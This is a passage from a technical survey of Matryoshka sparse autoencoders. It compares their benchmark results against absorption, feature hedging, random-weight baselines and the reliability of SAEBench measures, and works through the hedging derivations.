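Here $\mathbf{r}_m$ is the part of the sample that the first *m* latents fail to reconstruct, and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_m$ is an attempted reconstruction of it from only the dead latents that this prefix adds to the previous one. The factor $s_m$ reduces the term when fewer than 384 latents in that group are dead. The new term improved the Matryoshka SAEs' scores, especially at low L0, and reduced but did not eliminate dead latents. The problem therefore seems to come at least partly from how the SAEs are trained, though nobody has yet removed it completely.

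### Conflicting scores on the same benchmark

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report a very different ranking in an appendix. They trained four designs on SynthSAEBench, and the Matryoshka SAE matched the true directions worst:

| Design | Match at *k* = 20 | Match at *k* = 100 | Variance explained at *k* = 20 | Variance explained at *k* = 100 |
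|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 90% | 95% |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 84% | 89% |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 80% | 89% |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 77% | 84% |

The high TopK scores do not contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't test that design. The conflict is that Matryoshka SAEs come out ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU in one set of experiments and behind them in the other. The two sets differ in several ways:

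| | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 4,096 | not stated |
| Active latents per sample | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Training samples | 200 million | not stated |
| Match score | one-to-one pairs | closest match, with sharing allowed |

The match score matters more than it may seem to. Korznikov and colleagues use the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). In their main synthetic experiment, they compare each true feature with its closest latent, so the corresponding average is

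$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \max_i\ \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_\ell.$$

MMCS lets several features share a latent and counts every feature, including those the dictionary has no room for. Suppose there are eight perpendicular features and only four latents. If each latent matches one feature exactly, the MCC is 1, but the MMCS is only 0.5 because four features have no match. If each latent is instead an equal blend of a different pair of features, each feature has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with its latent, so MCC falls to 0.71 and MMCS rises to 0.71.

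By the same reasoning, a narrow dictionary's MMCS is limited. With 16,384 features, a dictionary of 4,096 perfect single-feature latents would score about 0.36, since the remaining features would overlap with the latents only by chance. If each latent blended four features, the score would be about 0.5. An MMCS of 0.825 needs more than 10,000 latents. According to the appendix, its SAEs have the same hyperparameters as those in the main synthetic experiment, which had as many latents as features. If the appendix's SAEs did too, they had 16,384 latents, four times as many as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used.

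The ranking could change with SAE width. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that hedging gets worse as SAEs get narrower. An ordinary SAE with a latent for every feature no longer needs to blend features. A Matryoshka SAE of any width still has short prefixes with too few latents for the data, so training still pushes its early latents to blend features. Its advantage might therefore shrink or disappear at full width.

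This explanation assumes that MMCS averages over true features. The appendix describes MMCS only as a similarity "between true and learned features", which could also mean an average over latents. In that case, we could infer nothing about width from the scores, and MMCS would be close to MCC except that two latents could match the same feature. The conflict would then be harder to explain.

Sparsity explains some of the disagreement. At *k* = 20, the only setting that falls within the range Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, the Matryoshka SAE trails BatchTopK by 0.013. The gap grows to 0.114 at *k* = 100, which is about three times the true number of active features. But the Matryoshka SAE trails JumpReLU by more than 0.12 at both settings, so sparsity cannot explain all of the disagreement.

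Some of the SAEs in the appendix also appear to have been poorly trained. Given the same weights, BatchTopK should reconstruct about as well as TopK, because it keeps the largest values wherever in the batch they occur. Yet at *k* = 20 the BatchTopK SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 90% for TopK, so its training apparently missed a better solution. Matryoshka SAEs usually use BatchTopK as well, so the same problem could have held them back. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some settings for synthetic data and used their improved auxiliary term, but Korznikov and colleagues mention neither step for the appendix.

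*Sanity Checks* found a similar gap between TopK and the other designs in its main synthetic experiment. The data has 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and no hierarchy. A random direction in this set has a similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, more than twice the figure for SynthSAEBench. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK had a close match (a similarity above 0.8) for only three features. When their frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common.

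Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They also call its lead an artefact of the simplified data. On real activations, TopK SAEs did not beat their partly frozen, random versions any more clearly than other designs beat theirs. The synthetic experiment is still informative about the Matryoshka loss, because its data lack the hierarchy that every SynthSAEBench variant includes. Without that hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE has no clear advantage over BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

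Differences in width, sparsity and training could together explain the conflict, but the appendix gives too little detail to confirm this. For dictionaries much narrower than the set of features, the evidence from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is stronger because they state their settings and repeat each run with five seeds. Settling the matter would require training all the designs, including TopK, with both 4,096 and 16,384 latents and reporting both match scores.

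### A model that plays chess

Board games offer a compromise between synthetic data and ordinary language models. A network trained on game records develops its own activations, but the board position is known exactly at every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) introduced two scores based on these known positions.

The first score, coverage, measures how well individual latents detect yes/no properties of the board. One common list of properties covers whether each of the twelve kinds of piece is on each of the 64 squares, which makes 768 properties according to *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025). A latent predicts that a property is present when its value exceeds a threshold, set as a fraction of its maximum. Coverage is the average, over all properties, of the highest F1 score that any latent achieves at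 any threshold.

The second score, board reconstruction, measures whether the latents together are enough to recover the position. Researchers use 1,000 games to find latents that almost always predict some property correctly when they fire. They then predict the board in other games from whichever of these latents are active. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) explains that the two scores measure different tasks. Coverage uses the best latent for each property, while reconstruction uses all the labelled latents at once and calculates a single F1 score over the squares.

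Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with four other designs, including TopK, on a chess model with 512-dimensional activations. The Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others on both scores up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse above that. The designs' best results were also similar, and most were in the lower range.

Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the model's small size may partly explain the decline at high L0. An L0 of 150 is 29% of the model's 512 dimensions, whereas the 320 active latents in their densest SAE for Gemma-2-2B are only 14% of that model's 2,304. Model size would not explain why the Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at low L0.

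The choice of properties may explain that. The list may consist mainly of specific properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and leave out general ones, such as "f3 is occupied". An ordinary SAE could then absorb the general feature into latents for particular pieces without losing coverage, and a Matryoshka SAE would score no higher for keeping the general latent intact.

The chess model's true features are also less fully known than those of synthetic data. Researchers know where every piece is, but they don't know whether the network represents each combination of piece and square as a separate direction. A low score can therefore mean that the SAE missed a feature, or that the network never had a feature for that property.

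## Benchmark results on language and image models

For a language model, researchers have no list of true features or board position to check latents against, so they use indirect tests of what a good dictionary should make possible. Most of the evidence on Matryoshka SAEs comes from the tests in SAEBench. On these tests, Matryoshka SAEs clearly show less feature absorption than other designs, but it is much less clear that people would find their latents easier to understand.

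### What the tests measure

| Measure | Procedure | Result for a good dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Find the latents for each first letter, then count the words where another latent has taken over the letter's direction | Few such words |
| Splitting | Add latents to a first-letter classifier until more of them no longer help much | One latent per letter |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts by topic, language or sentiment from the one or few most informative latents | High accuracy |
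| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete the latents for an unwanted cue that a classifier has learned to use | The classifier's bias disappears |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents for one class | Only that class's classifier gets worse |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent from examples, then a judge predicts from the description where it fires | Correct predictions |

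SCR uses two attributes that people often associate, such as profession and gender. Researchers train a classifier for profession on biased data in which, say, every nurse is a woman and every member of the other profession is a man, so the classifier can succeed by detecting gender. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the resulting gain in accuracy divided by the original gap to a classifier trained on unbiased data. A dictionary with one clean gender latent should score higher than one that spreads gender over hundreds of latents for individual names.

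TPP uses several classes of the same kind, such as four professions, with a classifier for each. Researchers delete the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others. Scores on both tests depend on how many latents they delete, which ranges from 2 to 500 in SAEBench.

### The Gemma-2-2B comparison

Bussmann and colleagues trained their main Matryoshka SAEs, with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at five L0 values from 20 to 320. They compared these with six designs from SAEBench's collection: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) and P-Annealing (whose penalty gradually moves from L1 towards L0). All the SAEs were trained on the same data, in the same order, with the same hyperparameters.

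At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had far less absorption than the BatchTopK SAE and reconstructed slightly less well:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Some loss of explained variance is expected, because absorption is one way an ordinary SAE uses fewer active latents. The language model's predictions worsened less than the loss of variance suggests, and at higher L0 values its cross-entropy loss was about the same with either SAE's reconstructions. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses. This is possible because squared error counts all directions equally, including those with little influence on the next token.

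The Matryoshka SAEs also beat all six designs on SCR and TPP. On sparse probing, they beat BatchTopK at every L0 and all the other designs at the lower L0 values. The probing covered 35 yes/no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, program code and news.

Varying the dictionary size tests the theory more directly, because a larger dictionary creates more opportunities for absorption in an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging the scores over three L0 values. On almost every measure, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as they grew, while other designs often got worse. Members of the group had found the same pattern in December 2024, on layer 8 of the same model. Absorption stayed near 0.03 at every Matryoshka dictionary size but rose to about 0.29 in ordinary SAEs.

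The similar ranking in the SAEBench paper is not fully independent support, since Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both papers.

First letters may also be an easy case for the Matryoshka loss. Each of the 26 letters begins about 4% of words on average, so a latent for one letter reduces error on many tokens and is likely to end up in an early group. A rarer general feature may end up in the last group with its children, where no prefix separates them. The absorption rate of 0.05 therefore shows that the loss protects common parent features in a real language model, but it doesn't measure how well the loss protects rarer ones.

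### Shared directions and the meta-autoencoder

When absorption or composition occurs, the decoder directions of several latents share a component, such as "starts with E" or "red".

Bussmann and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction with its closest neighbour among the other decoder directions. The average similarity was substantially lower in Matryoshka SAEs than in the other designs.

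They also used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. It approximates each direction using a few entries from a smaller dictionary. If many latents' directions include a "starts with E" component, one entry for that component helps to reconstruct all of them. A more accurate reconstruction therefore indicates that the latents share more components.

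The test compared the Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents to ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of matching sizes. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many entries as the dictionary it reconstructed and used an average of four entries per direction. At the largest dictionary size, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. The BatchTopK figure rose with dictionary size, while the Matryoshka figure stayed fairly constant.

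The trend fits the theory, but the percentages are harder to interpret. The meta-SAE cannot distinguish absorption from composition, because both put a shared direction into a specific latent. Zero is also not the right target, because a language model may represent related concepts with overlapping directions, and a faithful dictionary would reproduce that overlap. The test shows that Matryoshka latents overlap less than BatchTopK latents, but not how much of the remaining 42% is a fault.

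### "Female words" in children's stories

In the ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents for the small model trained on children's stories, "Sue" and "Lily" each had their own latent, and the latent for female words failed to fire on some of those words.

Bussmann and colleagues then trained a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity. It had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but it also had a latent for female names that activated on all of them, including those two, and it still covered female words broadly. An analyst can therefore see from the active latents that the model treats "Lily" as a female name.

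They selected this single example to illustrate absorption. It makes the absorption score easier to picture but doesn't show how often general latents survive. They also built an online tool for browsing related latents across dictionaries, and they warn that its diagrams are targeted explorations and do not represent the full structure of the model.

### Are the latents easier to understand?

To score automated interpretability, Bussmann and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial language model, describe and judge 1,000 latents from each SAE. Matryoshka latents scored better than those of many other designs but about the same as BatchTopK latents, even though an intact latent should be easier to interpret than one with hidden exceptions.

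The December 2024 experiment gave less clear results. All its SAEs scored between 0.84 and 0.88. The smaller dictionaries nested in the Matryoshka SAE did slightly better than separate BatchTopK SAEs of the same size, but the later groups of latents did somewhat worse, and the researchers noted that the differences could be noise. They also called the sparse probing results mixed. Accuracy did not rise steadily as the nested dictionaries grew, even though each one contains all the latents of the smaller ones. The researchers therefore suspected that the test was not choosing the best latents. The later paper reports clearer probing gains, but for another layer and a larger dictionary, so the two results do not contradict each other.

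The outermost latents were also the hardest to explain in Peter and Søgaard's experiment, which supports the pattern across groups. Any gain in readability may therefore be limited to the general latents in the early groups, which are a minority of the dictionary.

The usual test can also barely detect absorption, because its examples would seldom show that a latent for words beginning with E fails to activate on "elephant". A better test would deliberately include such exceptions, for example by checking a letter latent's description against a long list of words.

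Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that automated scores may not capture what matters to people. They leave it to future work to test whether people find Matryoshka latents easier to interpret and more useful for analysing a model. Such a study would need to test interpretability and usefulness separately, because a person might label a latent correctly from its examples and still be misled by it when tracing how the model handles a particular input.

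### How reliable are the measures?

All these comparisons assume that a higher score means a better SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this assumption for six SAEBench measures, in three ways:

- To measure noise, Chanin scored the same SAE from Gemma Scope five times with different random seeds.
- To test validity, the study compared scores on synthetic versions of the tasks with how well 35 SAEs matched the true features of SynthSAEBench.
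- To see whether scores improve with training, it scored two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs repeatedly over 1.5 billion tokens.

In the table below, the third column gives the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be noise. The fourth gives the rank correlation between the scores and the match to the true features, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse.

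| Measure | Score on the fixed SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true match | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 | Rises |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable | Rises |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 | Falls for both BatchTopK SAEs |
| SCR, 500 deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls |
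| TPP, 10 deleted | 0.025 | about 0.04 | −0.03 | Rises slightly |
| TPP, 500 deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 | Falls |

Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. With ten latents deleted, the difference in TPP between two SAEs would need to exceed the fixed SAE's score to be meaningful. TPP also correlated more strongly with the true match when the task concerned features too rare for the dictionary to represent, which suggests that it partly measures how latents mix features.

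With ten latents deleted, SCR ranked the SAEs fairly well on the standard synthetic data, but it gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more deleted, better SAEs tended to score worse, probably because a good dictionary represents the unwanted cue with a single latent, so deleting many latents mostly removes information that the classifier needs. With ten deleted, the correlation between SCR score and SAE quality also ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 when the synthetic features were changed in how often they occurred or how much their strengths varied.

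The fall in scores during training is weaker evidence, because it counts against the measures only if training improves an SAE, as Chanin assumes. The ordinary objective rewards absorption, so a BatchTopK SAE's latents could absorb more as its reconstruction improves. As this explanation would predict, with ten latents deleted, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but rose very slightly for the Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents. But absorption can't explain why both scores also fell for Matryoshka SAEs when more latents were deleted. The audit doesn't cover absorption, so it can't determine whether the scores fell because of absorption or because of a fault in the measures.

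Sparse probing did better, but it stops distinguishing SAEs once they are reasonably good. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified single synthetic features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five and tunes each classifier more carefully. With five latents, a difference as small as 0.008 is larger than the noise.

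Of Bussmann and colleagues' results, the lead on SCR and TPP is therefore the least reliable, even though it looked like the clearest evidence of better-separated concepts. The lead on sparse probing is more credible. Chanin did not audit the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than overall quality. The difference between absorption scores of 0.05 and 0.49 is unlikely to be noise, because it is large and has recurred at another layer.

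Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one, two, three or four randomly drawn prefixes per step, in addition to the full dictionary, and repeated each version with three training seeds. The versions differed clearly on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use. On nine scores, including SCR with ten latents deleted, a different version came first with each seed. Reconstruction was consistently best with a single drawn prefix and got worse with each one added. A single run can't establish which version is better when the scores are this close, as with the slight advantage of fixed over random prefixes on SCR and sparse probing.

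### Random baselines

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a dictionary could achieve by chance. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. If the benchmarks measure learned features, fully trained SAEs should do much better than these. There are three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random, and training adjusts only the encoder and biases.
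- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the input weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They tested L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, and repeated most of the tests on Llama-3-8B. The table shows their BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The random directions for the frozen decoder have the same covariance as real activations, so they are not completely independent of the data.

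| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

RAVEL tests causal editing. For example, researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the language model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

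The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, close to the 0.90 for full training. When Korznikov and colleagues read the text that activated some of the best-scoring latents, they found coherent themes in the frozen versions too, such as words for kindness or expressions about deadlines. A few interpretable latents are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary captures the model's features.

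Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because no single version matches full training on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing with one latent but does poorly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Full training was significantly better in all 30 repeated comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is poor evidence that two versions are equal.

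The two decoder-frozen versions can also learn more than the name "frozen" suggests, because their encoders are trained. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that latents wrote the wrong directions. Its sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. A good score on these tests with a random decoder therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has learned nothing.

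The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. A direction of length one can keep that similarity to its starting value $\mathbf{u}$ and still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad 0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1.$$

In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a latent that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can still align with a feature far better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of a given feature having a similarity of 0.8 or more to any starting direction, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a perpendicular component of at most 0.31. The score for probing with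 one latent fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the score for causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so the scores depend only modestly on how far latents can move from their starting directions.

The frozen encoder is the fairest baseline for probing because its latents respond to random combinations of the input. With one latent, it scored 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This gain over guessing is about 60% of the fully trained SAE's gain. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept moderately well, so a good absolute score is weak evidence of good latents. A small lead in sparse probing can still reflect better latents.

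SCR and TPP do better when checked against random baselines. Chanin tested an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights, adjusted to have the same L0 as a trained one, and it scored close to zero on both tests. The tests can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, even though they are unreliable for ranking trained SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared existing SAEs from four layers of CLIP's image encoder with SAEs of the same shape and random weights. For rarely active latents, they looked at images that produced strong, medium and weak activations. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 responded to clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison is informal and does not include the CLIP version of the Matryoshka SAE.

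None of these experiments includes a partly frozen Matryoshka SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues did not measure absorption. The absorption score counts only words for which a single other latent has taken over the letter's direction. A dictionary of random directions would rarely contain such a latent, so it could have a low absorption rate without having a good latent for any letter. The Matryoshka SAE's stronger probing results make this explanation of its low rate less likely, but scoring a frozen-decoder version on the first-letter task would test it directly.

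## Distortions that the Matryoshka loss leaves or adds

The Matryoshka loss depends on the assumption that small dictionaries learn clean general features because they have no room for specific ones. If the shortest prefix learns "animal" correctly, a later latent for "bird" does not have to represent "animal" as well. David Chanin tested this assumption in the discussion under Nabeshima's original post and found that it fails in a very simple case, an SAE with one latent trained on synthetic data with a parent feature and two child features. The latent should have matched the parent, but its direction also contained part of each child. A Matryoshka SAE with one latent in its short prefix and three in total had the same problem, and each of its child latents also contained a negative component of the other child.

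This is feature hedging. It matters for Matryoshka SAEs in particular because every short prefix is a small dictionary.

### Why a single latent leans towards the child

Let the perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be the directions of the parent and child. When the parent is present, the activation is $\mathbf{p}$ on 80% of tokens and $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ on the other 20%, where the child is also present. The SAE has one latent with direction $\mathbf{d}$ and no biases.

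For any unit vector $\mathbf{d}$, the best latent value is $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, which leaves a squared error of $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$. The lowest average error therefore comes from the direction with the largest average $(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$. That average equals $\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{d}$, where, with the parent as the first coordinate,

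$$\mathbf{M} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top] = 0.8\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best direction is the leading eigenvector of $\mathbf{M}$, which is proportional to $(1, 0.236)$. Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with the parent and 0.23 with the child.

| Squared error | Clean latent | Best latent |
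|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (80%) | 0 | 0.053 |
| Parent and child (20%) | 1 | 0.553 |
| Average | 0.200 | 0.153 |

Squaring makes one large error worse than several small ones. The best latent therefore accepts a small error whenever the parent is alone, because this nearly halves the large error when the child is present. If the child's share of the parent's cases is *q*, the angle $\theta$ between the best direction and the parent satisfies

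$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{1-q},$$

so for a rare child the similarity is roughly *q*. For "starts with E" and "elephant", where *q* is 0.1, it is 0.11.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso trained such an SAE on data where the child feature was present in 20% of the parent's cases. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, close to the calculated ratio of 0.236. An earlier blog-post version of *Feature Hedging* gives a quadratic equation for the minimum, whose solution agrees with the eigenvector. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the parent latent already fires whenever the child is present, so including some of the child's direction adds no firings.

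### How hedging differs from absorption

Absorption pushes the parent latent's encoder away from the child, whereas hedging pulls it towards the child.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Arises when | Both features have latents | One feature has no latent |
| Parent's encoder | Leans away from the child | Leans towards the child |
| Parent's decoder | Unchanged | Leans towards the child |
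| Features affected | Parents and children | Any correlated features |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

The fifth row shows why hedging is the more widespread problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried a second feature that was present on 20% of samples with the first feature and on 10% of those without it. The SAE's single latent mixed the two features under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one, because in this setup mixing makes the latent fire on extra samples, which a strong penalty discourages. When they reversed the percentages, so that the second feature was less common on samples with the first, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. Giving the SAE two latents solved the problem in both cases.

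An SAE can mix features when too few latents are active, just as it can when it has too few latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained an SAE with 50 latents but an L0 of only 5. The SAE learned mixed latents and reached a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. A short Matryoshka prefix has both disadvantages, since it has fewer latents than the full dictionary and fewer active ones.

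### Evidence from language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so *Feature Hedging* measures hedging by how an SAE's old latents change when new ones are added. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent, giving that feature its own latent should remove this part from the old one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. For each old latent, they measured how much its decoder direction differs between the two versions within the space spanned by the new latents. The hedging degree is the average of this difference over the old latents, minus the same figure for 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption by a new child latent should leave the parent's decoder direction unchanged.

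In one example, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. It had apparently been a general latent with some of the stylesheet feature mixed in.

Across dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than in wider dictionaries, and it never reached zero. The shortest prefix of Bussmann and colleagues' main SAE has 2,048 latents, which is well within the range where hedging was severe. Very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than low width did.

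From this, *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the paper doesn't report the hedging degree of a Matryoshka SAE. A short prefix also isn't quite the same as a small SAE, since its latents also learn from the losses of longer prefixes. In the SAEs trained on children's stories, Nabeshima noticed that the weaker activations of Matryoshka latents sometimes seemed less interpretable than those of ordinary latents. Small ordinary SAEs had this problem to some extent too. It may be a symptom of hedging between merely correlated features, which would make a latent fire weakly on tokens that contain only the other feature.

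### How the prefix weights set the balance

The amount of hedging in a Matryoshka SAE depends on how much of the loss comes from prefixes that contain the parent latent but not the child latent. Call this share *w*, and suppose the parent is in the first group. When the parent is alone, every prefix has an error of $\sin^2\theta$. When the child is also present, only the prefixes without its latent have an error, equal to $1 - \sin 2\theta$. Ignoring sparsity, the average to minimise is

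$$(1-q)\sin^2\theta + w\,q\,(1-\sin 2\theta), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2wq}{1-q}.$$

If *w* is 0, there is no hedging and no protection against absorption. If *w* is 1, the parent latent hedges as much as it would in an SAE with no child latent.

With five equally weighted prefixes, *w* is 0.2 for a child in the second group and 0.8 for one in the last. *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting the prefixes unequally:

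$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2,$$

leaving aside the auxiliary and sparsity terms. The full dictionary has a weight of 1, and each shorter prefix has the weight of the next longer one times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss and a multiplier of 0 an ordinary SAE. For a child in 20% of the parent's cases, the formula gives these similarities between the parent latent and the child feature:

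| Child's position | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Second group | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Last group | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The reweighting therefore reduces hedging only modestly. However, *Feature Hedging* also aims to make hedging and absorption cancel out, since hedging adds part of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it. In a test with one parent and three equally common children, an SAE with one latent in its short prefix hedged when that prefix had too much weight and absorbed when it had too little. At a prefix weight of 0.25, the SAE's latents were nearly perfect.

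When the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best weight, 0.17, the parent latent hedged slightly with the most common child and lost a little to absorption by the rarest. This is probably because absorption saves the same amount each time a child occurs, however common the child is, whereas hedging with a child increases with its share of the parent's cases. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but did not try it.

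They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 32,768 latents in five groups, the first with only 128, using ten random seeds per multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than the standard Matryoshka loss and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and still scored well on absorption. Scores on spurious correlation removal were better at higher multipliers, which they could not explain. Chanin later found in an audit that neither spurious correlation removal nor targeted probe perturbation reliably ranks trained SAEs, so the disagreement may mean little. The gain in sparse probing is more credible, especially with ten seeds. It supports putting less weight on short prefixes but doesn't establish that reduced hedging caused the improvement.

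A multiplier of 0.75 is also a smaller change from equal weights than the size-based weights that Bussmann and colleagues rejected. It gives the shortest prefix about 10% of the total weight, compared with 20% under equal weights and 3% under the size-based weights.

Another proposed remedy changes how the loss measures error. If the loss used the length of the error vector instead of its square, the clean parent direction would be best in the example with a 20% child, with an average error of 0.2 compared with 0.33 for the leaning one. But this loss can also have a local minimum at a mixture of the two features, where training can get stuck. The blog-post version of *Feature Hedging* therefore starts with the squared error and switches to the unsquared one during training, a method called snap loss.

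Snap loss removed hedging in small synthetic tests, including one with a Matryoshka SAE. It failed when many features were strongly correlated or when a parent always occurred with at least one of its children. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs with snap loss were indistinguishable from standard ones on SAEBench over five seeds. Hedging in real models may be too strong for snap loss to remove, or too weak for the benchmark to detect.

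### Is a leaning parent wrong?

Nabeshima doubted that a parent latent should contain nothing of its children. Suppose a parent feature has two children that never occur together, each present in 40% of the parent's cases. The activations then form three clusters with fairly similar directions, one for the parent alone and one for each child. A sensible dictionary might have a general latent that is active for all three clusters, plus a latent for each cluster. The general latent's direction would then include some of each child. Nabeshima called this argument sketchy and thought the discussion had produced no good answer about how an SAE should behave in such cases. Chanin replied that an SAE should recover the true features at least when researchers have chosen them, because an SAE that fails such a simple test is hard to trust on a language model.

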